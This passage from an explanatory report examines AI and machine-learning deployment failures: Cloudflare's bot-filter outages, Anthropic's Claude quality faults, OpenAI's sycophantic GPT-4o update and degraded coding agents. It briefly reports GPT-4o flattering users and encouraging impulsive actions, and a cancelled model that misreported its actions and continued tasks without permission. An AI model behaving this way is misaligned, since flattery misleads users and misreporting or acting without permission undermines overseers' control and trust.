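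Such plans suit gradual drift better than a sudden shock. In April 2020 no manufacturer had a year of COVID-19 patients to train on, and switching off the alarm was quicker. The tests in a plan are also only as reliable as the diagnoses they use, so a retrained alarm could pass because the earlier alarm had influenced which patients doctors tested and treated. The plans cover only products that go through FDA review, and federal law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Hospitals have to set and enforce such conditions themselves for exempt software.

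## A database change that broke a machine-learning filter and the websites behind it (Cloudflare, November 2025)

The FDA's change control plans cover a manufacturer's changes to its own model, but a model can also fail when someone changes a system it depends on. On 18 November 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic between websites and their visitors, changed the permissions on a database. Within half an hour, a bot-detection program that depended on the database was crashing, and visitors to many websites got error pages for about three hours. The outage affected services including X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service.

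Cloudflare's chief executive published a post-mortem that evening, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). It includes the database query, the error message and a timeline, so readers can check much of the explanation themselves.

### The model and its feature file

Each request to a website that uses Cloudflare passes through a program called the core proxy, which applies the customer's settings and runs a series of security modules. One module, Bot Management, includes a machine-learning model that estimates whether a person or an automated program (a bot) sent the request. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means the request almost certainly came from a bot, and 99 means it almost certainly came from a person. A website's owner can write rules based on the score, for example to block every request that scores below 30.

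The model bases its score on features, which are traits of a request, such as its headers or signals from the browser. A configuration file lists the features the model uses. A database query rebuilt this feature file every five minutes, or 288 times a day, far too often for a person to review each version. Cloudflare sent each new version to every machine in its network. Prince explains that the company has to distribute the file quickly because the people who run bots change their tactics quickly.

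### From a permission to a crash

The query ran on ClickHouse, database software that spreads a large table over many machines. A database named "default" gives users a combined view of the table, and another named "r0" holds the pieces stored on each machine. Users could already reach r0 indirectly, but when they listed a table's columns, they saw only those in default. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making access to r0 explicit, a reasonable security improvement that would let the system apply permissions and limits to each user's queries separately.

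The query that built the feature file requested the name and type of every column in a table called "http_requests_features" without specifying a database. Once r0 became visible, the query returned columns from both databases, so the same features appeared in the file more than once.

The proxy reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features, and the model was using about 60. The new file contained more than 200. The code that loaded it detected this and returned an error, but the next instruction was written as if loading could not fail, so the program stopped.

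Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 features is 120, which is under the limit. The file may have also listed features that the model was not using, but he gives no row count. There is little doubt that the file caused the failure, because restoring an older version ended it. A smaller file full of duplicates would have passed the size check, and Prince does not say how repeated features would have affected the scores.

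| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers start changing the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop new files and successfully test an old one |
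| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Elsewhere in the post, Prince puts the start at 11:20. ThousandEyes observed failures from about 11:30, which fits the timeline better. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan from 19 December, lists the outage as about two hours and ten minutes long, but Prince's times imply at least three hours.

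The crash also disabled other Cloudflare products. Workers KV, a data store, received its requests through the proxy. Access, which checks who may open a company's private applications, depended on Workers KV, so most people could not log in to those applications. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHA puzzles, failed to load. Cloudflare uses Turnstile on its own login page, so customers who were not already logged in generally could not reach the dashboard to change their settings. Even after 14:30, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of an hour.

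### Why engineers suspected an attack

Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. Every five minutes, a query produced a new file for the network. The file was bad if the query ran on an updated part of the cluster and good otherwise, so each new file could break the network or repair it. If half the cluster had been updated and each query ran on a random part, three consecutive files would include both good and bad ones 75% of the time. Once the whole cluster had been updated, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

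Internal faults seldom come and go like this, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks. Its status page, which it hosts entirely outside its own network, also went down at the same time. This was a coincidence, but it made some engineers think an attacker was targeting both the network and the page. heise online's *Cloudflare Outage* reports that Prince speculated in an internal chat that one of the largest botnets was showing its strength. The first visible symptom also misled engineers because it appeared in Workers KV, where they tried limiting accounts and redirecting traffic. By the time a spokesperson spoke to Axios (2025) that day, Cloudflare had found no evidence of an attack and was blaming an oversized configuration file.

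The suspicion of an attack was understandable, but it slowed the diagnosis. Engineers took about two hours from the first alert to identify the feature file as the cause. Two clues might have helped them find it sooner. Changes that arrive at five-minute intervals suggest a scheduled job more than an attacker, and the database change had begun only 23 minutes before the first errors. Prince does not say whether the engineers had a single list of recent changes to consult. Cloudflare has since introduced one for the whole company.

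Updating the database gradually gave customers almost no protection, because a single updated part of the cluster could produce a faulty file for the entire network. The gradual update mainly made the problem harder to diagnose.

### Zero scores in the old proxy

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one written in the programming language Rust. When the two versions received the bad file, the new one crashed. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0.

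In Cloudflare's scoring system, 0 means that the model did not evaluate the request. Because 0 is also below 30, a customer's rule that blocked scores below 30 would have blocked every visitor. A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have let in every visitor, including bots. Prince acknowledges that customers who used scores to block bots would have seen many false positives, while those whose rules did not use scores noticed nothing. The scores of 0 did not trigger an error message.

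The old proxy's failure did less harm to most websites because their traffic kept flowing, so at 13:05 engineers switched Workers KV and Access to it. Errors fell, even though the old proxy was reading the same bad file.

### Where the defect lay

The model does not seem to have been at fault. Engineers restored service with an older feature file, without retraining anything. Prince reports no measurements of the model's accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate model would have failed, because the proxy crashed before the model could produce a score. Cloudflare's later description of the trigger as a "failed rollout" of its machine-learning classifier is therefore misleading.

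The neighbouring parts also worked roughly as their builders intended. The database listed its columns accurately, and the limit protected the proxy's memory. The outage came from an unwritten assumption that a query for column names would return only those in the default database. The engineers who changed the permissions could have discovered this assumption only by finding and reading the query, or by testing the change together with the programs that used the database. The outage was therefore an interoperability defect. It was also a maintenance defect, because the assumption was harmless until an update made it false.

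This failure fits CISA's category, which covers flaws in how people implement and run an AI system. The bot model needed fresh configuration every few minutes, so Cloudflare had an automatic process that sent unreviewed files to its whole network, and that process was part of running the AI system. The crash itself was not specific to AI, because an overlong list of blocked addresses could have crashed the same proxy.

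### Checking generated files as strictly as user input

Programmers routinely check user input, because users make mistakes and some are hostile, but they are more inclined to trust files their own company's software produces. The first fix Prince lists is to check Cloudflare's generated configuration files the same way as user input.

The proxy already had one such check, the limit of 200 features, but no safe way to continue when a file failed it. A check for repeated feature names would have caught this fault regardless of the file's length. Comparing each file with the previous one would also have caught it, since the number of rows had at least doubled within minutes. Such a comparison sometimes blocks a legitimate change. For example, if it allows growth of 20% and engineers deliberately increase the number of features from 60 to 90, someone has to approve the new file by hand, but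 this takes little work.

These checks work best before the file leaves the system that builds it, because a rejected file then never reaches customers. The proxy should still check what it receives, in case the file is damaged in transit or the builder's check has a bug. Naming the database in the query would also have prevented the outage and is the easiest fix, but it would not protect against other wrong assumptions.

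### Staged rollout of configuration

Cloudflare releases new software first to its own employees, then to customers on the free plan, and then to growing shares of everyone else. If a health measure worsens at any stage, the system restores the old version automatically. In its December plan, Cloudflare acknowledged that configuration changes had skipped both the staged release and the automatic rollback. A tool called Quicksilver delivers configuration changes from customers and Cloudflare staff to 90% of servers within seconds.

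Suppose Cloudflare had first sent each feature file to machines handling 1% of its traffic, then waited five minutes before sending it to the rest. A bad file would have disrupted 1% of traffic for five minutes, equivalent to a full outage of three seconds, and the system could then have held back later files until someone investigated. Every improvement to bot detection would reach most customers five minutes later, but that seems tolerable for a file that is already up to five minutes old when its replacement arrives. Cloudflare concludes that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary". Near-instant deployment is easier to justify during an active attack, but the people deciding to skip the stages are then under pressure and more likely to make a mistake.

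A staged rollout also has to monitor more than server errors. The bad file produced none on the old proxy, so a check that counted only errors would have let it through. A sudden rise in the share of requests that scored 0 would have revealed the fault.

### Letting traffic through or blocking it

When a filter stops working, it fails open if it lets traffic through and fails closed if it blocks traffic. Cloudflare's new proxy in effect failed closed, though nobody seems to have chosen this for the bot filter. The table compares the two failures that happened with two alternatives.

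| When the feature file is unusable | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy stops (new version) | Get an error page | Get an error page |
| Every request scores 0 (old version) | Blocked on sites that block low scores | Blocked on the same sites |
| The proxy keeps the last good file | Get in as usual | Mostly caught, except perhaps those using the newest tactics |
| The proxy skips the bot score | Get in | Get in unless another filter stops them |

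Keeping the last good file is the best choice here because a feature list from ten minutes ago is nearly as useful as a new one. This approach also requires an alarm, because without one a company could run on an old file for months while bots adapted to it.

If there is no good file to fall back on, whether the filter should let traffic through or block it depends on what it protects. A news site loses little if some bots read its articles for an hour, but a shop under attack from password-guessing programs might prefer to go offline. Cloudflare said in December that it would probably let customers choose for some services. Access guards private applications, so it should fail closed, as it did in November. Prince reports that nobody whose login failed reached an application.

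Failing closed is not always safer overall, because customers may respond by removing the filter themselves. A customer who routes visitors around Cloudflare restores the website but loses Cloudflare's other defences as well as the broken filter. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had improvised during the outage, including who approved emergency changes to their internet routing and whether "just for now" arrangements had become permanent.

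### How much an off switch would have helped

Prince also promised more global "kill switches", which turn off one feature across the whole network. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes an earlier failure that shows their value. A badly written firewall rule exhausted the processors that handled Cloudflare's web traffic worldwide. Once engineers managed to turn the firewall off, traffic recovered within two minutes, and the whole outage lasted 27 minutes.

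But engineers first have to know what to turn off. In 2019 they identified the firewall after 18 minutes, while in November 2025 they were not confident that the feature file was the cause until 13:37. Using a switch at that point, if it worked in two minutes, would have saved about 50 minutes of a three-hour outage. Keeping the last good file could have prevented nearly all of the outage, even if nobody understood the cause.

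Cloudflare caused another outage on 5 December 2025 when its engineers used a switch to turn off an internal testing tool. The tool was getting in the way as they worked to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the switch correctly skipped the tool's test rules, but that code in the old proxy then looked for the results of those rules and failed when it found none. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule.

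Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) nevertheless defends kill switches, arguing that every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and engineers then need ways to change it while it runs. That seems right. The lesson is to test the switch before an emergency on every type of rule it can disable.

### The same weakness in later outages

The December outage repeated both main faults from November, although it did not involve the bot model. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and a program failed because its code relied on data that was not there. In December the old proxy failed and the new one kept working, so finishing the move to the new version would have prevented that outage but not the November one. Cloudflare had already decided to roll out configuration changes in stages but had not finished the work.

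On 20 February 2026, part of the repair programme caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and engineers were automating the removal of blocks that customers no longer wanted. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the failure to a request for the blocks awaiting deletion. The request included the name of the filter, "pending_delete", but no value for it. The receiving program treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, which the clean-up task then began deleting.

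This closely resembles the November fault. In both cases a request was not fully limited, the result contained more than the engineers expected, and another program acted on it without checking. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that made changes on its own.

The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer blocks in 50 minutes, which made some customers' services unreachable. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. Tuber and Trumic fairly credit the gradual pace with limiting the damage, but an engineer still had to find the task and stop it, whereas a proper staged rollout would have stopped by itself. Cloudflare now plans an automatic cut-off for withdrawals that are unusually fast or broad.

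A smaller fault in January also came from an unstated assumption. According to Cloudflare's list of post-mortems, a change to its public address-lookup service altered the order of the records in its answers. Some programs could not handle the new order, and the relevant internet standards are ambiguous about how records should be ordered.

### Repairs

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the repair programme was complete. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration in stages, monitors the network's health and reverses a bad change automatically. If the proxy cannot read a new feature file, it keeps the old one, or lets traffic through if it has no old one. Written engineering rules now require services to check the data they receive from other systems and ban the Rust instruction behind the November crash, except in tests and build scripts. AI code reviewers flag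 any code that breaks the rules, and a person then has to look at it. Cloudflare also created backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services in an emergency, and more than 200 people practised using them in April.

Cloudflare writes that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is believable, because the staged release and the fallback to the old file could each protect customers if the other failed. Feeding the original bad file to the repaired system would be a simple and convincing test, but Cloudflare has not published one. It also writes that configuration changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases", without listing the exceptions.

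Cloudflare's history is a reason for some caution. In 2019, engineers also suspected an attack at first, the faulty rule also went out worldwide through Quicksilver, and staff could not log in to their own tools because the login service depended on the failing network. Graham-Cumming promised staged rollouts for firewall rules and wrote that he believed such an outage would "never recur". Six years later, the bot model's feature file still went to every machine without a staged rollout, and emergency access was still too slow. The 2019 promise covered the type of file that had failed but not similar ones. Snapstone is a broader repair because it can handle any kind of configuration, but Cloudflare's teams have to define what goes into it, so they could still leave out a type of file that nobody considers dangerous.

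As of August 2026, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems included no outage after the repairs. But it also omitted the February outage, so the list isn't enough to establish that there were none.

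## Language models that got worse after changes by their developers

In August and September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. The faults were hard to recognize because users still got fluent answers, and a bad one could have been chance. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month, when the complaints had become more frequent.

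Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, traces the complaints to the systems that deliver the models' answers; the models had not changed.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Not published |
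| Probable words dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a very long context window, and from 5 August some short requests went to the servers for that version. Those servers gave worse answers to short requests, and Anthropic does not explain why.

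On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers. The change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% on 31 August. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were less affected, as the share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock or 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

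Misrouting even a small share of requests can affect many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A coding agent sends many requests, and if each had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

Anthropic's routing tends to keep a conversation on the same server, so requests were not misrouted independently. With independent routing, about 15% of 20-request conversations would include a misrouted request, usually just one. If every conversation stayed on one server, only 0.8% would be affected, but all 20 of their requests would be misrouted. A few users would then find Claude consistently worse while most noticed nothing, which probably explains some of the contradictory reports.

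### Corrupted output and dropped words

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to a word that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

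The third fault began with a repair to an earlier problem. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable word. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which word was most probable. For example, a 32-bit step might record the highest probability as 0.413, while a 16-bit step rounds the same word's probability to 0.412. A program that keeps only words with a probability of at least 0.413 would then discard the most probable word. Engineers added a workaround for this problem.

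In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the step that shortlists the most probable words. To save time, this step used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together) and model configurations, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

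After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 95%, "located" 3% and "a" 2%. If "Paris" is missing from the shortlist, the program picks "located" 60% of the time, and the user gets a poor answer even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

This fault was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. They then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

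### Why ordinary tests missed the loss

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs standard tests of ability and safety, has engineers try the model, and deploys it to a small group. None of these checks revealed the faults. Simple arithmetic shows how a test could miss the misrouted requests.

Imagine a model that answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, average accuracy falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a test result and the true accuracy due to chance, is:

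standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, which is more than ten times the loss. The difference between a run before the change and one after it has a larger standard error, about 2.5 points, because chance affects both runs.

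The table gives the number of questions each run would need for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Comparison | Fall in accuracy | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, before and after 0.8% go astray | 0.16 points | About 980,000 |
| All requests, before and after 16% go astray | 3.2 points | About 2,600 |
| Wrong servers against right servers | 20 points | About 80 |

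A longer test is therefore a poor remedy, because finding the fault in the overall average takes about 12,000 times as many questions as testing each kind of server separately.

The test questions also have to take the same route as customers' requests. If a test goes straight to a correctly configured server, it cannot detect that customers' requests are going elsewhere, however many questions it includes. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on "true production systems" to catch faults like the load-balancing error, which suggests that its earlier tests did not always run on those systems.

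Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and correct the line, and a test that checks only the finished program then records a success. The user still waits longer and may use more of a paid allowance.

### What delayed the diagnosis

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own version of some software. The stray characters and dropped words affected only Anthropic's own service, while misrouting also occurred on Bedrock and Vertex AI. For a few days in late August, a Sonnet 4 user could encounter two of the faults and possibly all three. No single cause would have explained all the evidence.

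Anthropic also limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users' privacy, but it kept engineers from seeing many of the answers they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed too ordinary to be the cause.

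Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. The three faults explain the reported symptoms well, and the detail about the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chips) is unlikely to have been invented. But Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by two of the faults, so outsiders cannot judge how many of the complaints the three faults account for.

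### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training could produce such flattery. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had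 been limiting flattery.

Invented scores show how this can happen. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 0.6, two new signals 0.2 each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

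Adding both new signals makes training favour flattery, but engineers who test them one at a time find no problem, because the frank answer still scores higher with either signal alone.

OpenAI's numerical tests of the finished update generally looked good, as did an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impression. It released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

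Anthropic's tests were too noisy to detect a small loss in quality, whereas OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the model rather than the quality OpenAI cared about. Running OpenAI's test on ten times as many users would not have helped, because it would only have made the company more confident that people liked the flattering version.

OpenAI could have asked the testers which answers bothered them and spent a few days writing a test based on those answers. Their unease was vague, and a company that delayed every launch over vague unease would release very little, but OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The delay would have done little harm, since the update was meant to be a subtle improvement.

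In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite warnings about its behaviour because it did well on other measures. OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the metrics look good. It seems to have acted on this promise in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model was less "lazy" than before but had got worse in two other ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission.

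### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic published a second post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April 2026, seven months after its first. In it, Anthropic attributes a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The API, which other companies use to build on Claude, was unaffected.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default "effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort the program sometimes appeared to freeze, and internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

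Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is narrowly true because the model itself stayed the same, but the company knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers in return for speed. It told users about the change inside the program and let them switch back, although most kept the new default.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use on later turns. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a programming error made the program delete it again on every later turn and keep only the most recent piece. The agent could then repeat work, because the conversation still included its edits but not its reasons for them. The repeated deletions also seem to have used up people's usage allowances faster, because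 the program could no longer reuse stored copies of the conversation.

A later experiment on another company's model suggests that losing earlier reasoning can greatly reduce performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI changed both settings together and tested the model on unfamiliar puzzle games, so the result does not show how much losing reasoning affected Claude Code's performance.

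Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff all missed the deletion error. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, the newer Opus 4.7 found the error if given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

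In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's messages. They told Claude to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance. But when engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed the prompt's lines one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the limits on 20 April. A drop on one test among many could be due to chance, but this one looks more credible because it appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

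Much as in 2025, several changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, early complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem. The causes were new, so the 2025 fixes to routing and word selection would not have prevented the problem. Anthropic had also promised more sensitive evaluations in 2025, but its tests in 2026 were again too narrow.

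### Codex, GLM-5 and requests answered by another model

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small faults and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. Repeatedly compacting a conversation into a summary also lowered quality, presumably because each summary could lose more detail.

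In a third problem, which closely resembled Anthropic's stray Thai characters, Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. OpenAI limits which words the model may choose next so that its output fits a required format, and an error in this step produced sequences unlike those the model had been trained on. The fault affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

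Tibo also found that people were connecting Codex to more tools over time, and recommends simpler setups because they work better. Some of the decline that users noticed may therefore have come from their more complex setups. A developer that treats every wave of complaints as proof of a fault could reverse changes that did no harm.

In May 2026, OpenAI found two more faults that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the faults within a day of acknowledging the complaints but did not explain what they were. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. The first notice gave no cause and did not make clear whether answers had become worse or only slower.

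The Chinese developer Zhipu AI's GLM-5 models produced garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks when its service was busy, according to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's own account. Zhipu's systems handle hundreds of millions of coding requests a day, and a test on a quiet server could easily miss a fault that depends on heavy traffic.

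These accounts are too few to show how common each fault is, but all three companies reported stray or garbled characters. Anthropic and OpenAI also both had trouble with how their coding agents shorten long conversations.

A user may also get worse answers because a different model is answering. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that safeguards against hacking rerouted a small share of GPT-5.3-Codex requests to another model, and that OpenAI was adding messages to notify users when this happened. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (2026), a blog post for Codex users, criticizes the command-line version for not showing people who log in through ChatGPT which model handled each turn. These users therefore cannot tell a deliberate substitution from a fault.

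### What each safeguard would have caught

The table gives a rough judgement of whether four kinds of check would have exposed the main faults. "Live tests" means continuously sending test questions through the systems that handle customers' requests and looking at the average score.

| Fault | Live tests | Comparison of outputs across servers | Gradual release | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
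| Misrouted requests | Not at 0.8%, possibly at 16% | Yes | Only if it covered load balancing | Yes, but slowly |
| Stray characters | Only with a check for them | Yes, with enough samples | Yes, with a check for them | Yes |
| Dropped words | Unlikely | Yes, at the right batch sizes | Possibly | Some |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Only with a test for it | No, every server ran the same model | No, users in the trial liked it | Yes, within days |
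| Deleted reasoning | Only if test sessions sat idle for an hour | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Word limits in the prompt | Yes, with a broad enough test | No | Possibly | Yes |

Live tests would be more useful if engineers also separated the scores by server type, but the extra comparisons would produce more false alarms. A company that checks four models on five server types every hour makes 20 comparisons an hour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get an average of one false alarm an hour, and engineers would soon stop checking the alerts. If it responded only to differences that chance produces once in 10,000 comparisons, it would get a false alarm about every three weeks. It could still detect a 20-point gap, but it would need about 220 questions per server type instead of 80.

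Methods for comparing outputs across platforms are most developed for open models, which any company can download and host. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a verification tool that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, released with its K2.6 model. An earlier version, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of prompts to another company's service and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own. It checks in particular whether the model calls tools at the same points and passes them the same kind of information.

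In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer found a fault while running Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for hosting language models, and trying to match the results from Moonshot's service. The fix was to use copies of the model with an updated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. This was an interoperability defect because the fault was in how the model and the hosting program worked together.

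Comparing two servers' finished answers can be misleading, because a harmless rounding difference may change one word and then the rest of the answer. Engineers can avoid this by giving both servers the same text and comparing the probabilities they calculate for the next word. The most probable word might be missing from a faulty server's results. The test must also use realistic batches of requests, or it could miss a fault like the one in Anthropic's shortlist.

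Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but it also needed to monitor those groups with a measure sensitive to the fault. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains stray foreign characters, a 500-question test has a 61% chance of producing none. Among 10,000 answers from a trial group, about 10 would contain them, which would stand out because the normal number is close to zero. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. As at Cloudflare, the routine change that did much of the damage also has to be released gradually.

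User reports were the only signal that revealed the problem in nearly every case, though seldom quickly. They are more useful when the company can link each report to the machine that produced the answer, as OpenAI did for Codex. For example, a service might normally get 400 complaints a day, 20 of them about answers from a type of server that handles 5% of requests. If a fault in those servers adds 40 complaints, the total rises by only 10%, which could be due to ordinary daily variation or a critical news story. But complaints about that server type triple to 60, far more than chance would explain.

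User reports also partly solve the privacy problem, because a user who submits a conversation allows engineers to read it. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved employees towards the setup that customers use, so that the companies notice more faults themselves. Anthropic had found that its staff were often testing a different version of Claude Code.

### Rolling back a model

OpenAI noticed by Sunday 27 April that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems across its systems. Changing the prompt was a sensible stopgap because a company can do it in minutes, but it does not undo the model's training.

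Developers need to know which change caused a problem before they can roll it back. OpenAI had one obvious candidate, a large update from three days earlier. Anthropic had made three relevant changes between 25 and 29 August, on top of a routing fault from 5 August. On 2 September it reversed the change that had caused the stray characters, but some Sonnet 4 users would still have been getting poor answers from the wrong servers. Engineers could easily have concluded from the remaining complaints that the rollback had failed. Leaving a few days between changes would make it easier to identify the cause of a problem and to see whether a rollback had worked, but it would also slow improvements.

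Rolling back a change can be worthwhile even when the cause of a fault is uncertain. Anthropic reversed the word-selection change on Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the fault there. This was a low-risk precaution because the older code was known to work reasonably well.

Anthropic wrote new code to fix the routing error, because there was no earlier version to restore, and began to deploy it on 4 September. The fix reached Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock on 18 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* (2025). Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), had marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the fix reached Bedrock.

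Customers who build products on a model can often choose a dated version, which lets them test the developer's next update before adopting it. This protects them from a change like the one to GPT-4o, but it would not have helped with Anthropic's 2025 faults, which were in the systems running the model rather than in the model itself.

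## What larger collections of incidents, outages and recalls show

The cases above have unusually detailed public records, so they may not be typical of AI failures. Larger collections contain less detail about each event but cover far more events. They can show which failures people report most often and, where a company logs its faults thoroughly, what usually causes those faults, but they don't show how often AI systems fail.

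### Damage by agents with no attacker

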